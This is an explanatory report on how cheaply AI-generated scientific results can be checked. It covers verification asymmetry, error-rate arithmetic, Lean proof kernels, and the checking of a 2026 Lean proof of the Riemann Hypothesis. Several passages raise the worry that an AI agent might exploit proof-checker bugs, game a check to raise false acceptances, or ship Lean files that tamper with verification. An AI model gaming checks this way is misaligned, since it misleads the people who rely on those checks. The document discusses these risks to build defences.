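# Which scientific fields allow cheap checking of AI-generated results

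## What it costs to check a scientific result

Verification means establishing whether a claimed scientific result is correct. A mathematician does it by reading another's proof line by line, a chemist by making a compound that a colleague predicted, a medical team by running a clinical trial. Depending on the field, checking a result can take anything from milliseconds on a computer to several years and thousands of patients.

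The difference matters more now that AI systems can produce proofs, programs, molecules and data analyses quickly and cheaply. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, argues that the labour of producing a plausible paper used to roughly filter out unreliable ones, and that AI has weakened this filter without making checking comparably easier. In this report, a candidate is a result that an AI system has proposed but nobody has checked. How useful candidates are to a field depends on how much time and money each check takes and how often checks go wrong.

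### Correct, new and important

Verification only checks whether a result is correct. A correct result may not be new, and one that is both correct and new may not matter to anybody. For example, an equation giving the sum of two random 900-digit numbers is true and almost certainly new, but no journal would publish it. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (Zong and Zhang, 2026) notes that a paper may be "correct but unimportant", or valuable though nobody has replicated it.

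Ma calls the three properties validity, novelty and significance, and holds that validity often takes the most labour to judge. A referee can form a first opinion of novelty and significance from the abstract, a figure and knowledge of the field. To judge validity, the referee has to find the central claims, locate the evidence for each, recover unstated assumptions, and test whether the evidence supports the claims. Prose makes this harder because the author flattens a web of dependencies into linear text, and every reader must rebuild the web.

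Ma attributes this effort to the form of the paper, though, and in another form correctness can be easier to check than novelty or value. When a mathematician writes a proof as code for a proof assistant (software that checks each step), verifying it takes little effort, but people still have to decide whether the theorem is new or worth having.

Zong and Zhang propose eight increasing levels of checking whether a result is correct, each supporting a different claim. Checking one step of a proof supports only that step. Running the original code shows whether it produces the reported outputs. Reproduction recreates the results with substantially the same data and procedure, while independent replication tests the finding against new evidence. Running the code and reproducing the results can both miss a biased sample, because both reuse the original data. Calling a result "verified" is therefore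 ambiguous unless the level is specified.

### Verification asymmetry

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei observes that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. The difference in effort between finding a result and checking it is called the verification asymmetry. Solving a sudoku, for example, means trying many digits against many constraints, but checking a finished one only requires confirming that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes holds the digits 1 to 9.

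The gap between finding a result and checking it can be far larger in mathematics. John D. Cook's *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* explains that recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, but anyone who claims to have them can prove it with one multiplication, which takes a split second. Internet encryption relies on this difference in difficulty.

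Proving that a single large number is prime also takes a lot of computation, but the prover can supply a certificate, a short piece of extra data that lets others confirm the answer quickly. A Pratt certificate for 31, for example, consists of the prime factors of 30 (2, 3 and 5) and the number 3. The checker raises 3 to the power 30, divides by 31 and finds remainder 1. The checker then does the same with the powers 30/2, 30/3 and 30/5 (15, 10 and 6) and gets remainders 30, 25 and 16, none of which is 1. Therefore the powers of 3 leave every remainder from 1 to 30 when divided by 31, which can happen only if 31 is prime. For a very large number, finding the factors takes the most computation. The checker skips that step but must also confirm, by the same method, that the factors are prime.

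Cook lists other cases. Substituting a proposed solution into a differential equation shows whether it works, however it was found. Some optimisation problems yield a certificate that no better solution exists, so a phone can confirm what a large computer found. Showing that a problem has no solution is usually harder, because it is difficult to know when one has looked hard enough, though certificates sometimes exist for that too.

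Checking a result can be as hard as producing it, or harder. Wei points out that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that following someone else's data-processing script can take as long as writing one. He also notes that anybody can propose a diet like "eat only bison and broccoli" in a few seconds, but finding out whether it benefits a general population would take years.

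A finished sudoku grid contains everything needed to check it, whereas checking the dietary claim about bison requires evidence from people's bodies over time. In *LLM verification* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham makes a related distinction between properties whose ground truth is human judgment, which are cheap to verify, and properties whose ground truth lies out in the world, which are expensive to verify. He notes that an outsider can prove they have made a breakthrough in mathematics or machine learning, but that this has historically been much harder in economics.

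Asymmetry is the ratio of the work of finding a result to the work of checking it, so checking can take a lot of work even when the ratio is favourable. For example, a proof that took ten years to find has a tenfold asymmetry if an expert needs a full year to referee it.

### Five conditions for easy checking

Wei breaks down "easy to verify" into five properties:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
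2. Speed: a check takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: many checks can run at the same time.
4. Low noise: the outcome of the check tracks the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. A graded score: the check can rank many solutions to one problem, beyond sorting them into right and wrong.

Jason Wei's example of a problem with all five properties that make checking easy is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven unit hexagons. A program can measure any proposed packing immediately, and a smaller outer hexagon is a better answer. A claim about the best diet is much harder to check. People may agree on what health is, but each trial takes years, needs its own volunteers and gives noisy results.

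Wei proposes what he calls the verifier's law: the ease of training an AI system on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. This is because of reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model makes many attempts, receives a score for each and shifts towards whatever scored well. Fast, cheap and accurate scores let the model take more learning steps and learn more from each. Wei predicts that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify.

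Wei's evidence is the history of AI benchmarks, most of which were easy to check and most of which AI systems have solved. This supports half of his claim by showing that AI learns checkable tasks quickly. It doesn't show how slowly AI learns other tasks, because few benchmarks are hard to check. A benchmark needs a scorer, and Wei observes that tests without the first four properties would struggle to become popular.

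The LessWrong post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tested twelve models released over three years on one research-reproduction task. A fine-grained measure of partial progress showed that an ability that had seemed to appear suddenly had followed a steady trend, visible years earlier. The earliest attempts were so far from correct that a check would have had nothing to grade, which made the task itself look unverifiable. One task is thin evidence, but it suggests that verifiability depends partly on how good the attempts are, so tasks that are hard to check now may become easier to check as models improve.

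Forecasters disagree about how much more slowly AI will improve at hard-to-check skills, and this greatly affects their predicted dates. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) modelled AI research as needing two sorts of judgment. One is whether a small experiment's gains will carry over to a large one, which feedback teaches quickly. The other is whether the measured gains correspond to real value, which is hard to supervise. If judgment of real value improves by half a standard deviation a year and the other sort by three, the model predicts AI that outperforms top experts in February 2029. If both improve by three, it predicts June 2027. The twenty-month difference depends on these assumed rates.

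### Is checking easier than finding in general?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks that people over-generalise from cases like the sudoku. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he traces the intuition that checking is easier than solving to an open question in computer science, whether P equals NP. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify, and most experts believe that some of these problems are hard to solve. If so, verifying is easier than solving among problems that are easy to verify, but Wentworth argues that this doesn't show the same for problems in general.

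His counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning that they finish instead of running forever. Writing such a program is trivial, but no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts. Someone writing a program can stick to simple cases, while a checker has to handle any program it is given, including one that an adversary built to fool it.

One commenter under the post makes a good argument that a checker need not accept hard cases. If a customer asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one of 6.0000001 inches, the customer can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, a checker can return a program to its author if it is unclear whether the program halts. Wentworth answers that returning doubtful cases helps little against an adversary, who will look for candidates that seem clearly right but are wrong. He adds that reviewing a paper is easier than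 writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error.

Some commenters would make results easier to check by changing what the author has to supply. No general method can decide whether a program computes a given function, but a proof that it does can be checked mechanically. Similarly, making a semiprime takes only one multiplication of two primes, but recognising a large one means factoring it, which is much harder. If the maker also supplies the two primes, checking becomes easy again.

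Another reply is that AI critics can make checking easier. Jan Leike, an AI alignment researcher, argues in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that a person who would struggle to find the bugs in a large body of code can much more easily judge whether a bug reported by an AI system is real. But as a commenter on Wentworth's post objects, confirming reported bugs doesn't establish that none remain. This is a limitation for secure software, or for a claim that a drug has no serious side effects, because the checker needs to know whether there are any problems left to find.

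Wentworth seems right about the general statement, and the replies seem right about candidates that can come with their own evidence. So in the sciences, much depends on whether a result can come with something like a certificate. A theorem can come with a proof, but a claim about how a diet affects a population has no equivalent, even if its author is willing to help.

### Expensive checks and missing checks

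People use "hard to verify" for very different situations. The LessWrong post *benchmarking real work* distinguishes tasks where the goal is unclear from tasks where the goal is clear but it is hard to tell whether anyone has reached it. Money helps only with the second kind.

A question can have a definite answer and still be hard to verify. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, illustrates this in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* with the example of whether a certain series of chemical reactions will yield a certain substance. The reactions either work or fail, but someone has to run them to find out. Running them costs money, and robots, cheaper reagents or a bigger budget will make more of these checks possible. Other checks require waiting, since a five-year forecast can't be scored until the five years have passed.

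No experiment or formal proof can decide which of two interpretations of a historical period is more illuminating, or whether a philosophical argument has identified the right concept, however large the budget. Readers can still judge such work, perhaps well, but they have no independent test of their judgments. Some empirical questions are nearly as hard to check. Whether a particular interest-rate cut prevented a recession has a definite answer, but nobody can rerun the year without the cut.

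Entire fields differ in similar ways. In *Easy To Hard Discipline Academic Careers Paths*, the economist Robin Hanson lists features that make academic work easier to judge, including more mathematics, faster feedback, easier replication, clearer identification of causes, subject matter that does not change over time, and fewer sources with a motive to deceive. He presents the list as his own view, without measurements. It fits quite well with Wei's conditions and adds that funders and researchers may want a particular claim to be true.

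### The arithmetic of checking

Three quantities determine how far to trust what passes a check. The base rate, p, is the share of candidates that are true before any check. The share of true candidates that the check accepts is s. The false-positive rate, α, is the share of false candidates that it wrongly accepts. When the check is a statistical test, s is its statistical power, the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real, and α is its significance threshold, which many fields set at 0.05. The share of accepted results that are true is then

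ps / (ps + (1 − p)α)

Suppose 5% of candidate results are true (p = 0.05), and a check accepts 90% of the true ones (s = 0.9) and 5% of the false ones (α = 0.05). Out of 1,000 candidates, the check accepts on average 45 of the 50 true ones and 47.5 of the 950 false ones, so slightly fewer than half of the accepted results are true.

| Check applied to 1,000 candidates (p = 0.05, s = 0.9) | True results accepted | False results accepted | Share of accepted results that are true |
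|---|---|---|---|
| One check, α = 0.05 | 45 | 47.5 | 49% |
| One check, α = 0.001 | 45 | 0.95 | 98% |
| Two independent checks, each α = 0.05 | 40.5 | 2.4 | 94% |

The bottom row shows why a second check is often worthwhile. Only the 92.5 candidates that pass the first check need it, so the total number of checks rises by about 9%. The two checks must be independent, however. If two referees rely on the same AI model, false results that the model fails to catch will pass both checks. For this reason, Zong and Zhang's formula for assigning checkers gives less weight to those who share a laboratory, a model or code with the work.

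The base rate, p, matters as much as the check. If p falls to 0.005, or one true candidate in 200, the share of accepted results that are true drops to about 8% at α = 0.05 and about 82% at α = 0.001. Ma's argument about the lost filter applies here. When a plausible paper took months of skilled work, people seldom wrote one about an idea they had no confidence in, which presumably kept p higher. That restraint disappears when papers take little work to generate. A careful AI system might still propose candidates with a higher base rate than a hurried researcher would, but estimating p requires checking a random sample of the candidates very thoroughly.

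The cost side is simpler. If generating a candidate costs g and checking it costs c, then each accepted true result costs

(g + c) / (ps)

since only a share ps of the candidates end up both true and accepted. With p = 0.05 and s = 0.9 it takes about 22 candidates to get one. Let generation cost $100 and checking $1,000, and the price is about $24,400. If AI cuts generation to $1, the price falls to about $22,200, a saving of 9%. Cutting the check to $10 as well brings it down to about $244. Where checking is the larger expense, cheaper generation barely changes the cost of knowledge, and it tempts people to produce more candidates than anyone can check.

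The cost formula leaves out the false-positive rate α, so the two formulas should be used together. A "check" that accepts everything costs nothing and has s = 1, so it looks good by the cost formula alone, but only a share p of the results it accepts are true. The formulas also treat α as fixed, but it can rise when an AI system optimises against the check and finds candidates that exploit its weaknesses.

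### Paying for the check in advance

Preparing before any candidate result arrives can often make checking easier. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics competition and a set of test cases for a programming problem. Running code against a hundred prepared cases takes a moment, whereas reading it for errors is tedious. Preparation helps only partly in his example of a request to name a Dutch footballer, where a list of famous players speeds up many checks but an obscure player still takes work to check.

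Building a checker in advance adds an upfront cost, and whether it saves money depends on how many candidates it checks. If the checker costs F to build and checks N candidates, the cost per accepted true result becomes (g + c + F/N) / (ps). A checker that costs $50,000 to build and cuts each check from $1,000 to $10 pays for itself by the 51st candidate, provided it is at least as accurate as the check it replaces. Building one for a question that comes up only once would be a waste. Preparation can also be the hard part, because stating exactly what a program should do, in a language a machine can test against, may take as much work as writing the program.

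Ma applies the same reasoning to readers. An author structures an argument once, but every referee and later user has to reconstruct it from the prose. Ma therefore proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" alongside the paper, a graph of the claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions and the links between them, so that others can inspect one link at a time. If a blueprint saved each of fifty readers two hours, it would be worth up to a hundred hours of the author's time. Ma's prototype is a proof of concept, and Ma grants that outside mathematics such a graph can make inspection easier but doesn't certify anything. The idea comes from tools that mathematicians built for proof assistants, where one program checks the proof of every theorem written in its language.

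## Proofs checked by a computer

Most mathematicians who write proofs as code use Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura created in 2013. They build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and proved theorems. The Lean FRO (2026), the non-profit organisation that develops Lean, reported in June 2026 that Mathlib had more than 270,000 theorems from over 750 contributors. Mathematicians can use any of these theorems in a new proof without proving it again.

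### Statements as types, proofs as programs

Programming languages sort data into types, such as whole numbers or text, and a compiler rejects a program that puts text where a number belongs. Lean extends this idea to mathematics. Every statement is a type, and its members are the proofs of that statement. To prove a theorem, a person or an AI writes a program that produces a member of the theorem's type, and Lean checks the proof by checking the program's type. Logicians call this the Curry–Howard correspondence.

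Here is a short theorem in Lean, that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```lean
theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k)
    (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n :=
  match ha, hb with
  | ⟨k, hk⟩, ⟨m, hm⟩ => ⟨k + m, by rw [hk, hm, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

Line 1 names the theorem and introduces two natural numbers, a and b. Line 2 assumes that a is even, with `ha` as evidence that a = 2k for some number k. Line 3 assumes the same about b. Line 4 states the claim that a + b = 2n for some n. The sign `:=` ends the statement, and the proof follows.

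Line 5 splits the two pieces of evidence into their parts. On line 6, `ha` yields the number k and a proof, `hk`, that a = 2k, while `hb` yields m and `hm`. The answer, to the right of the arrow, consists of the number k + m and a proof that a + b = 2(k + m). The command `rw`, short for "rewrite", builds that proof. It replaces a with 2k and b with 2m, then multiplies out the bracket using `Nat.mul_add`, a theorem from Lean's library, which makes both sides of the equation identical.

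The proof is therefore a function that takes two numbers, with evidence that each is even, and returns evidence that their sum is even. If the proof had `k * m` instead of `k + m`, the two sides would not match and Lean would report an error.

In the proof assistant Lean, `rw` is a program that outputs a fully explicit proof, called a proof term. A separate program, the kernel, checks that term step by step, so nobody has to trust `rw`. Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, describes this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms. The kernel applies the same rules whether the term comes from a person, a search program or an AI model. If a language model produces a thousand wrong proofs of a theorem, the kernel rejects them and only computing time is lost.

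### Several kernels

The kernel is software, so it can have bugs, and a bad enough bug would let it accept a proof of a false statement. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that people found very few such bugs for many years. In 2026 AI models became good at finding them, and a spike of discoveries followed in Lean's kernel and in other proof assistants. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless asked to.

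The usual defence is to export the finished proof as a data file and run it through checkers that other people wrote. Two examples are nanoda, written in Rust, and lean4lean, which closely follows the official kernel's implementation. A second checker helps most when its errors are independent of the first one's, and a checker that copies the official kernel's design may also copy its mistakes.

In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) describes a stronger defence, a checker with its own proof of correctness. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote this checker, con-leche, under Breitner's supervision. Claude also proved that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche can't accept a proof of a contradiction unless set theory is inconsistent. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker but not in the compiler that turns it into a running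 program. To guard against compiler mistakes, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust version, con-ron, and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm.

Relying on con-leche is a little circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is correct. A bug in the official kernel would cause harm only if it let through a faulty proof about con-leche and con-leche then accepted a faulty proof of the theorem at hand. That seems unlikely, and nanoda's check doesn't depend on con-leche's correctness proof.

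### What a kernel cannot catch

Lean's kernel checks that a proof term proves a particular statement from particular axioms. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who has long promoted Lean, explains in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) why this check isn't enough for AI-generated code.

**The formal statement may be wrong.** According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a Lean version that looks right and compiles, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is harmless because nobody can prove the false version. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous, and an author can also prove a different theorem. Of the 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 have code that doesn't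 state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

**A definition may be faulty.** A one-line theorem can depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions its statement depends on are in about 5,600 lines of code, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked the ones for the 26 exceptional cases, called sporadic groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that a proof exists. This is reasonable, since a wrongly defined group would probably leave a gap in the list and make the theorem false, and therefore unprovable. But the proof wouldn't reveal an error that made the theorem weaker.

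**The author may have assumed the answer.** Lean lets anyone declare an axiom, which needs no proof, and the placeholder `sorry` stands in for any missing proof. The command `#print axioms` reveals both. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three axioms:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: equivalent objects become equal once one groups them together.
- `Classical.choice`: one can pick an element from any non-empty collection.

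noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* warns about another shortcut, `native_decide`, which hands part of the check to the compiler, so readers have to trust much more code than the kernel.

**The code may tamper with the check.** Compiling a Lean file can run programs inside it, and a malicious file could in principle delete data or fake a result. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at millions of lines of AI-written Lean, he compiled them in a sandbox, an isolated environment. In a Lean community (2025) discussion, one participant distinguished such tricks from proofs of the wrong theorem, and a tool against one doesn't automatically stop the other.

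Comparator, which the Lean FRO dates to June 2026, is a defence against most of these failures at once. It works as follows:

1. The person who wants the theorem writes a challenge file with the exact statement and `sorry` in place of the proof. The file imports only libraries that this person trusts.
2. The author of the proof supplies a solution.
3. Comparator compiles the solution in a sandbox and exports it as plain data.
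4. It checks that the solution's theorem matches the challenge and that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
5. One or more kernels recheck the exported proof, where the author's code can no longer interfere.

Comparator can't check whether the challenge states what people mean by the theorem, so somebody still has to read the challenge. This may take a few minutes for a theorem that can be stated using Mathlib's definitions. According to Buzzard, stating the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, currently takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib.

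### The Riemann Hypothesis

The largest test of this system so far began on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. The zeta function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other complex numbers. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all of these others have real part 1/2. If he was right, the standard estimate of how many primes lie below a given number is never far from the true count. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the estimate is off by only 38,262, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026).

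Alpöge published a four-page note and the proof as Lean code. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives the code's size as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, about seven times as long as Mathlib. He and Claude worked on it from 6 October to 16 November. A written version had run past 250,000 pages, so he released the proof only as code.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* outlines the method. The mathematician, Alpöge, started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. One step in that proof uses calculus in a way that fails for whole numbers, and he found a substitute in a long chain of mathematical transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge wrote in a footnote that he was not yet expert in Claude's parts of the argument and that his account of them might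 make no sense, but that the Lean code should settle any doubt.

Alpöge proved the version of the Riemann hypothesis that Mathlib already contained. It states that if zeta is zero at a complex number s, then the real part of s is 1/2, unless s is −2(n + 1) for a natural number n, or s is 1. The first exception removes the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The second is there because a Lean function must return a value for every input. Zeta has no value at 1, so Mathlib's definition returns an arbitrary one, and if that were zero, 1 would be a meaningless counterexample. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that formalised the theory of the zeta function for Mathlib, including a formal statement of the hypothesis. Since experts had settled this definition before Alpöge's proof existed, checkers didn't have to read any definitions in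 his 17 million lines.

**The checks.** Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of his checks on the day of the release. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, listed these results as of 22:05 UTC:

| Check | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling all 175,187 files | No errors | Finished 16:43 UTC |
| Axioms used by the five main theorems | Only the three standard ones | Not given |
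| Official kernel, file by file | Accepted every file | Finished about 18:17 UTC |
| nanoda, on the exported proof | Accepted | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche, on the exported proof | Accepted | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| con-leche, comparing statements with the challenge file | All five theorems match | Finished 21:19 UTC |
| lean4lean, file by file | Accepted every file | Finished about 21:55 UTC |
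| Official kernel, on the exported proof | Still running | Single thread |
| Comparator, from start to finish | Still running | Not given |

Five files first hit lean4lean's limit on computation steps and passed once Sutherland raised it. The older copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean gave no verdict because they didn't support one construction in the proof. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so a version of the AI that helped find the proof also helped check it. But the checkers themselves produced the verdicts, and he published the files and commands so that others could repeat the work.

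According to HeadTopics, Sutherland also tested whether the proof could yield other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. This test guards against a fault in Mathlib's definition, which a comparison with that same definition can't detect.

On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof were correct, with the endorsement of the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported file. Comparator and con-leche had each confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's exactly. Several kernels, including con-ron and the official kernel, had accepted the exported proof.

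The timing of the official kernel's check of the full export is unclear. A Russian news report, *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), states that this run was still unfinished when Sutherland's log was updated on 22 November, but someone else may have finished it earlier. The timing makes little difference to the result, since the official kernel had already accepted every file one at a time and two other kernels had accepted the whole export.

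The nanoda run used about 37 hours of processor-thread time, and the con-leche run about 3.5. At five cents per thread-hour, the runs would cost roughly $1.85 and 17 cents. Those figures leave out the compilation that has to come first and the years of volunteer work on Mathlib, which doesn't have to be repeated for each new theorem. Even so, rechecking took minutes, while the original work took a mathematician and an AI system six weeks.

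James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, said he was "98 or 99 percent" confident in the proof while it was still being checked, according to a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* In the same report, Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Alpöge described the proof as a "complete argument before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics" (Mint, 2026). He intends to write it up properly. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has posted a draft explanation, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

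The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. It requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. According to unwire.hk, the certified code also covers the Generalised Riemann Hypothesis, but only for one family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

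On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete proof of the same hypothesis. He used a different approach and had worked for almost 12 years without AI. Conrad, who supervised his doctorate, thought the proof was credible and had no major gaps. An expert can judge a rough draft like this, but Lean can check it only after somebody fills in every missing step.

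### The cost of formalising

Formalising a proof used to take far longer than writing it. Mathematicians proved in 1976 that four colours are enough for any map, but a formal proof followed only in 2005 (MadMode, *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics*). The QED manifesto, a 1993 proposal to formalise mathematics on a large scale, responded to the objection that very hard proofs would take an "utterly ridiculous amount of work" by claiming that experts could manage within about ten times a skilled mathematician's effort.

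In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of Kepler's conjecture that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. He then led a project that finished formalising the proof in 2014.

Lean projects took less time, partly because many people could share the work. In 2019 the mathematician Peter Scholze finished a proof so complicated that he wasn't certain it was correct. Quanta Magazine (2021) reports that he contacted Buzzard about a year later, and by June 2021 Lean users had checked the result. Such projects rely on a blueprint so that people can prove one piece each. A blueprint is the kind of graph that Ma would like to see alongside other papers. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes software engineers who spent a few weekend hours helping to formalise the prime number theorem in this way.

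AI has since taken over much of this work. According to the Lean FRO's timeline, Google DeepMind announced in May 2026 that its AlphaProof Nexus system had autonomously solved nine problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. In September, Anthropic announced a Lean formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem. It is 13 million lines long, and Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile it. He then compiled it on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory that Anthropic lent him.

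In November, Axiom announced that its agents had translated the Stacks Project, a 7,654-page reference work on algebraic geometry, into about 16 million lines of Lean (Mehta, *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*). That is about 2,100 lines per page.

*Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model verify their own papers. Buzzard says in his introduction to the post that he probably would not have believed it in 2024.

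Now that proofs are easier to formalise, the difficulty is checking very large libraries of them. De Moura reports that one Lean project already exceeds 50 million lines and that people are proposing libraries of more than a billion. The current way of exporting proofs to outside checkers won't work at that size, so the Lean FRO is developing more compact file formats and ways to recheck only what has changed.

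People also have to read the definitions. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, welcome large-scale formalisation but warn that rushing to formalise everything would waste resources at best and more likely do lasting damage. Unread definitions, such as those behind the finite simple groups, are one danger, because thousands of later proofs could build on a faulty definition, pass the kernel and still be about the wrong object.

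### Lean outside mathematics

Lean can also check the deductions in scientific papers. In *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*, Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026) had AI agents answer scientific questions with Lean proofs, so a human had to read only the assumptions and conclusions.

One question was how likely the next ball drawn from a box of 50 is to be black, after someone has drawn ten black balls from it. Across similar boxes, the share of black balls averages 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A short prose answer can sound convincing without stating two assumptions, the shape of the distribution across boxes and the rule that drawn balls are not put back. A Lean proof must state both, because the conclusion doesn't follow without them.

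The other tasks were to estimate the number of fish in a lake, to find the best time to add salt to water as it heats, and to predict when a cup of coffee will cool to 60 °C. For each task, an agent proposed a mathematical model and derived its answer in Lean. Once Lean accepted the proof, a researcher reviewed the assumptions and conclusion and could send them back. Two agents based on different companies' models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, worked separately on every task.

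| Task | Lines in the full proof (Claude / GPT) | Lines a human read | Rounds of human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls in a box | 363 / 289 | 23 / 24 | 2 / 2 |
| Fish in a lake | 428 / 207 | 97 / 39 | 6 / 2 |
| Salt in heating water | 329 / 273 | 41 / 27 | 5 / 5 |
| Cooling coffee | 115 / 273 | 25 / 16 | 1 / 4 |

Both agents reached correct answers with accepted proofs on all four tasks. In total, the reviewers read 292 of 2,277 lines, about 13%. This figure probably overstates the saving, because the lines they read require judgment about the world. Deciding whether a heat-loss formula suits a particular cup takes knowledge of physics, while a step of algebra is either right or wrong. The reviewer must also be able to read Lean. The four tasks were small problems with known kinds of answer, so the experiment shows that the method can work but not how much time it would save on real research.

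Medvedev and colleagues point out that Lean checks whether a conclusion follows from given premises, but scientists often reason from observations to a general theory. No amount of data can formally prove such a theory on its own. The argument becomes provable only with a further assumption, such as a probability model for the data, and a human has to judge whether that assumption is reasonable. If the assumptions or the data are wrong, a valid proof can still lead to a false conclusion.

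Fields whose results are already theorems should gain the most. The Lean FRO's timeline for June 2026 includes the launch of StatLib, a library of mathematical statistics, and the announcement of EconLib, Axiom's library for economic theory. Much of economic theory consists of deductions about how a market behaves, given assumptions about its buyers and sellers. Lean can check whether the conclusions follow from the assumptions, which would save referees a lot of algebra. Economists would still need data to find out whether the assumptions are true.

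## Proofs written for human readers

Most mathematicians still write their proofs as prose, and other mathematicians check them by reading. These natural-language proofs leave out the steps that the author expects a trained reader to supply. When the author submits a proof to a journal, the editor sends it to referees, specialists who supply those steps and decide whether the argument holds.

### What a referee does

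Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, give a small example of a faulty proof of a true theorem. The theorem states that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is −1 or more. The proof factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claims that neither factor is negative in that range. A referee can refute the factorisation by checking x = 0, where p(x) is 1 but the product is −1. The correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), proves the theorem, because a square is never negative and neither is x + 1 when x is −1 or more.

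A research proof can have hundreds of steps, most of them harder to test than this one. Referees check whether each step follows from the earlier ones and whether the cited theorems apply. They also try extreme cases and look for counterexamples. When a step fails, they have to judge whether the author can repair it or must abandon the whole approach.

Much of the time spent checking a proof goes into filling in steps the author left out. An outsider may need a week to reconstruct a step justified only "by a standard argument", and in some areas only a handful of people know the standard arguments. Refereeing a typical proof takes half a year or more, according to *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026), though referees presumably spend most of that time on other work. Very long proofs take longer. One claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a statement about the prime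 factors of whole numbers, runs to more than 500 pages. Mathematicians needed six years to understand it well enough to spot potential flaws, according to the technology magazine Stuff.

Referees often save time by treating clear writing as a sign of sound reasoning, because a human author who explains a hard argument clearly has usually understood it. A language model writes confident, well-organised prose whether or not its argument is correct, so a referee has to read all of it with equal suspicion.

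### First Proof

In February 2026 a group of mathematicians began testing AI systems on ten questions that had come up in their own research (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof*). They had proved the answers but not published them, and they posted the answers in encrypted form. Anyone could try the problems for about a week.

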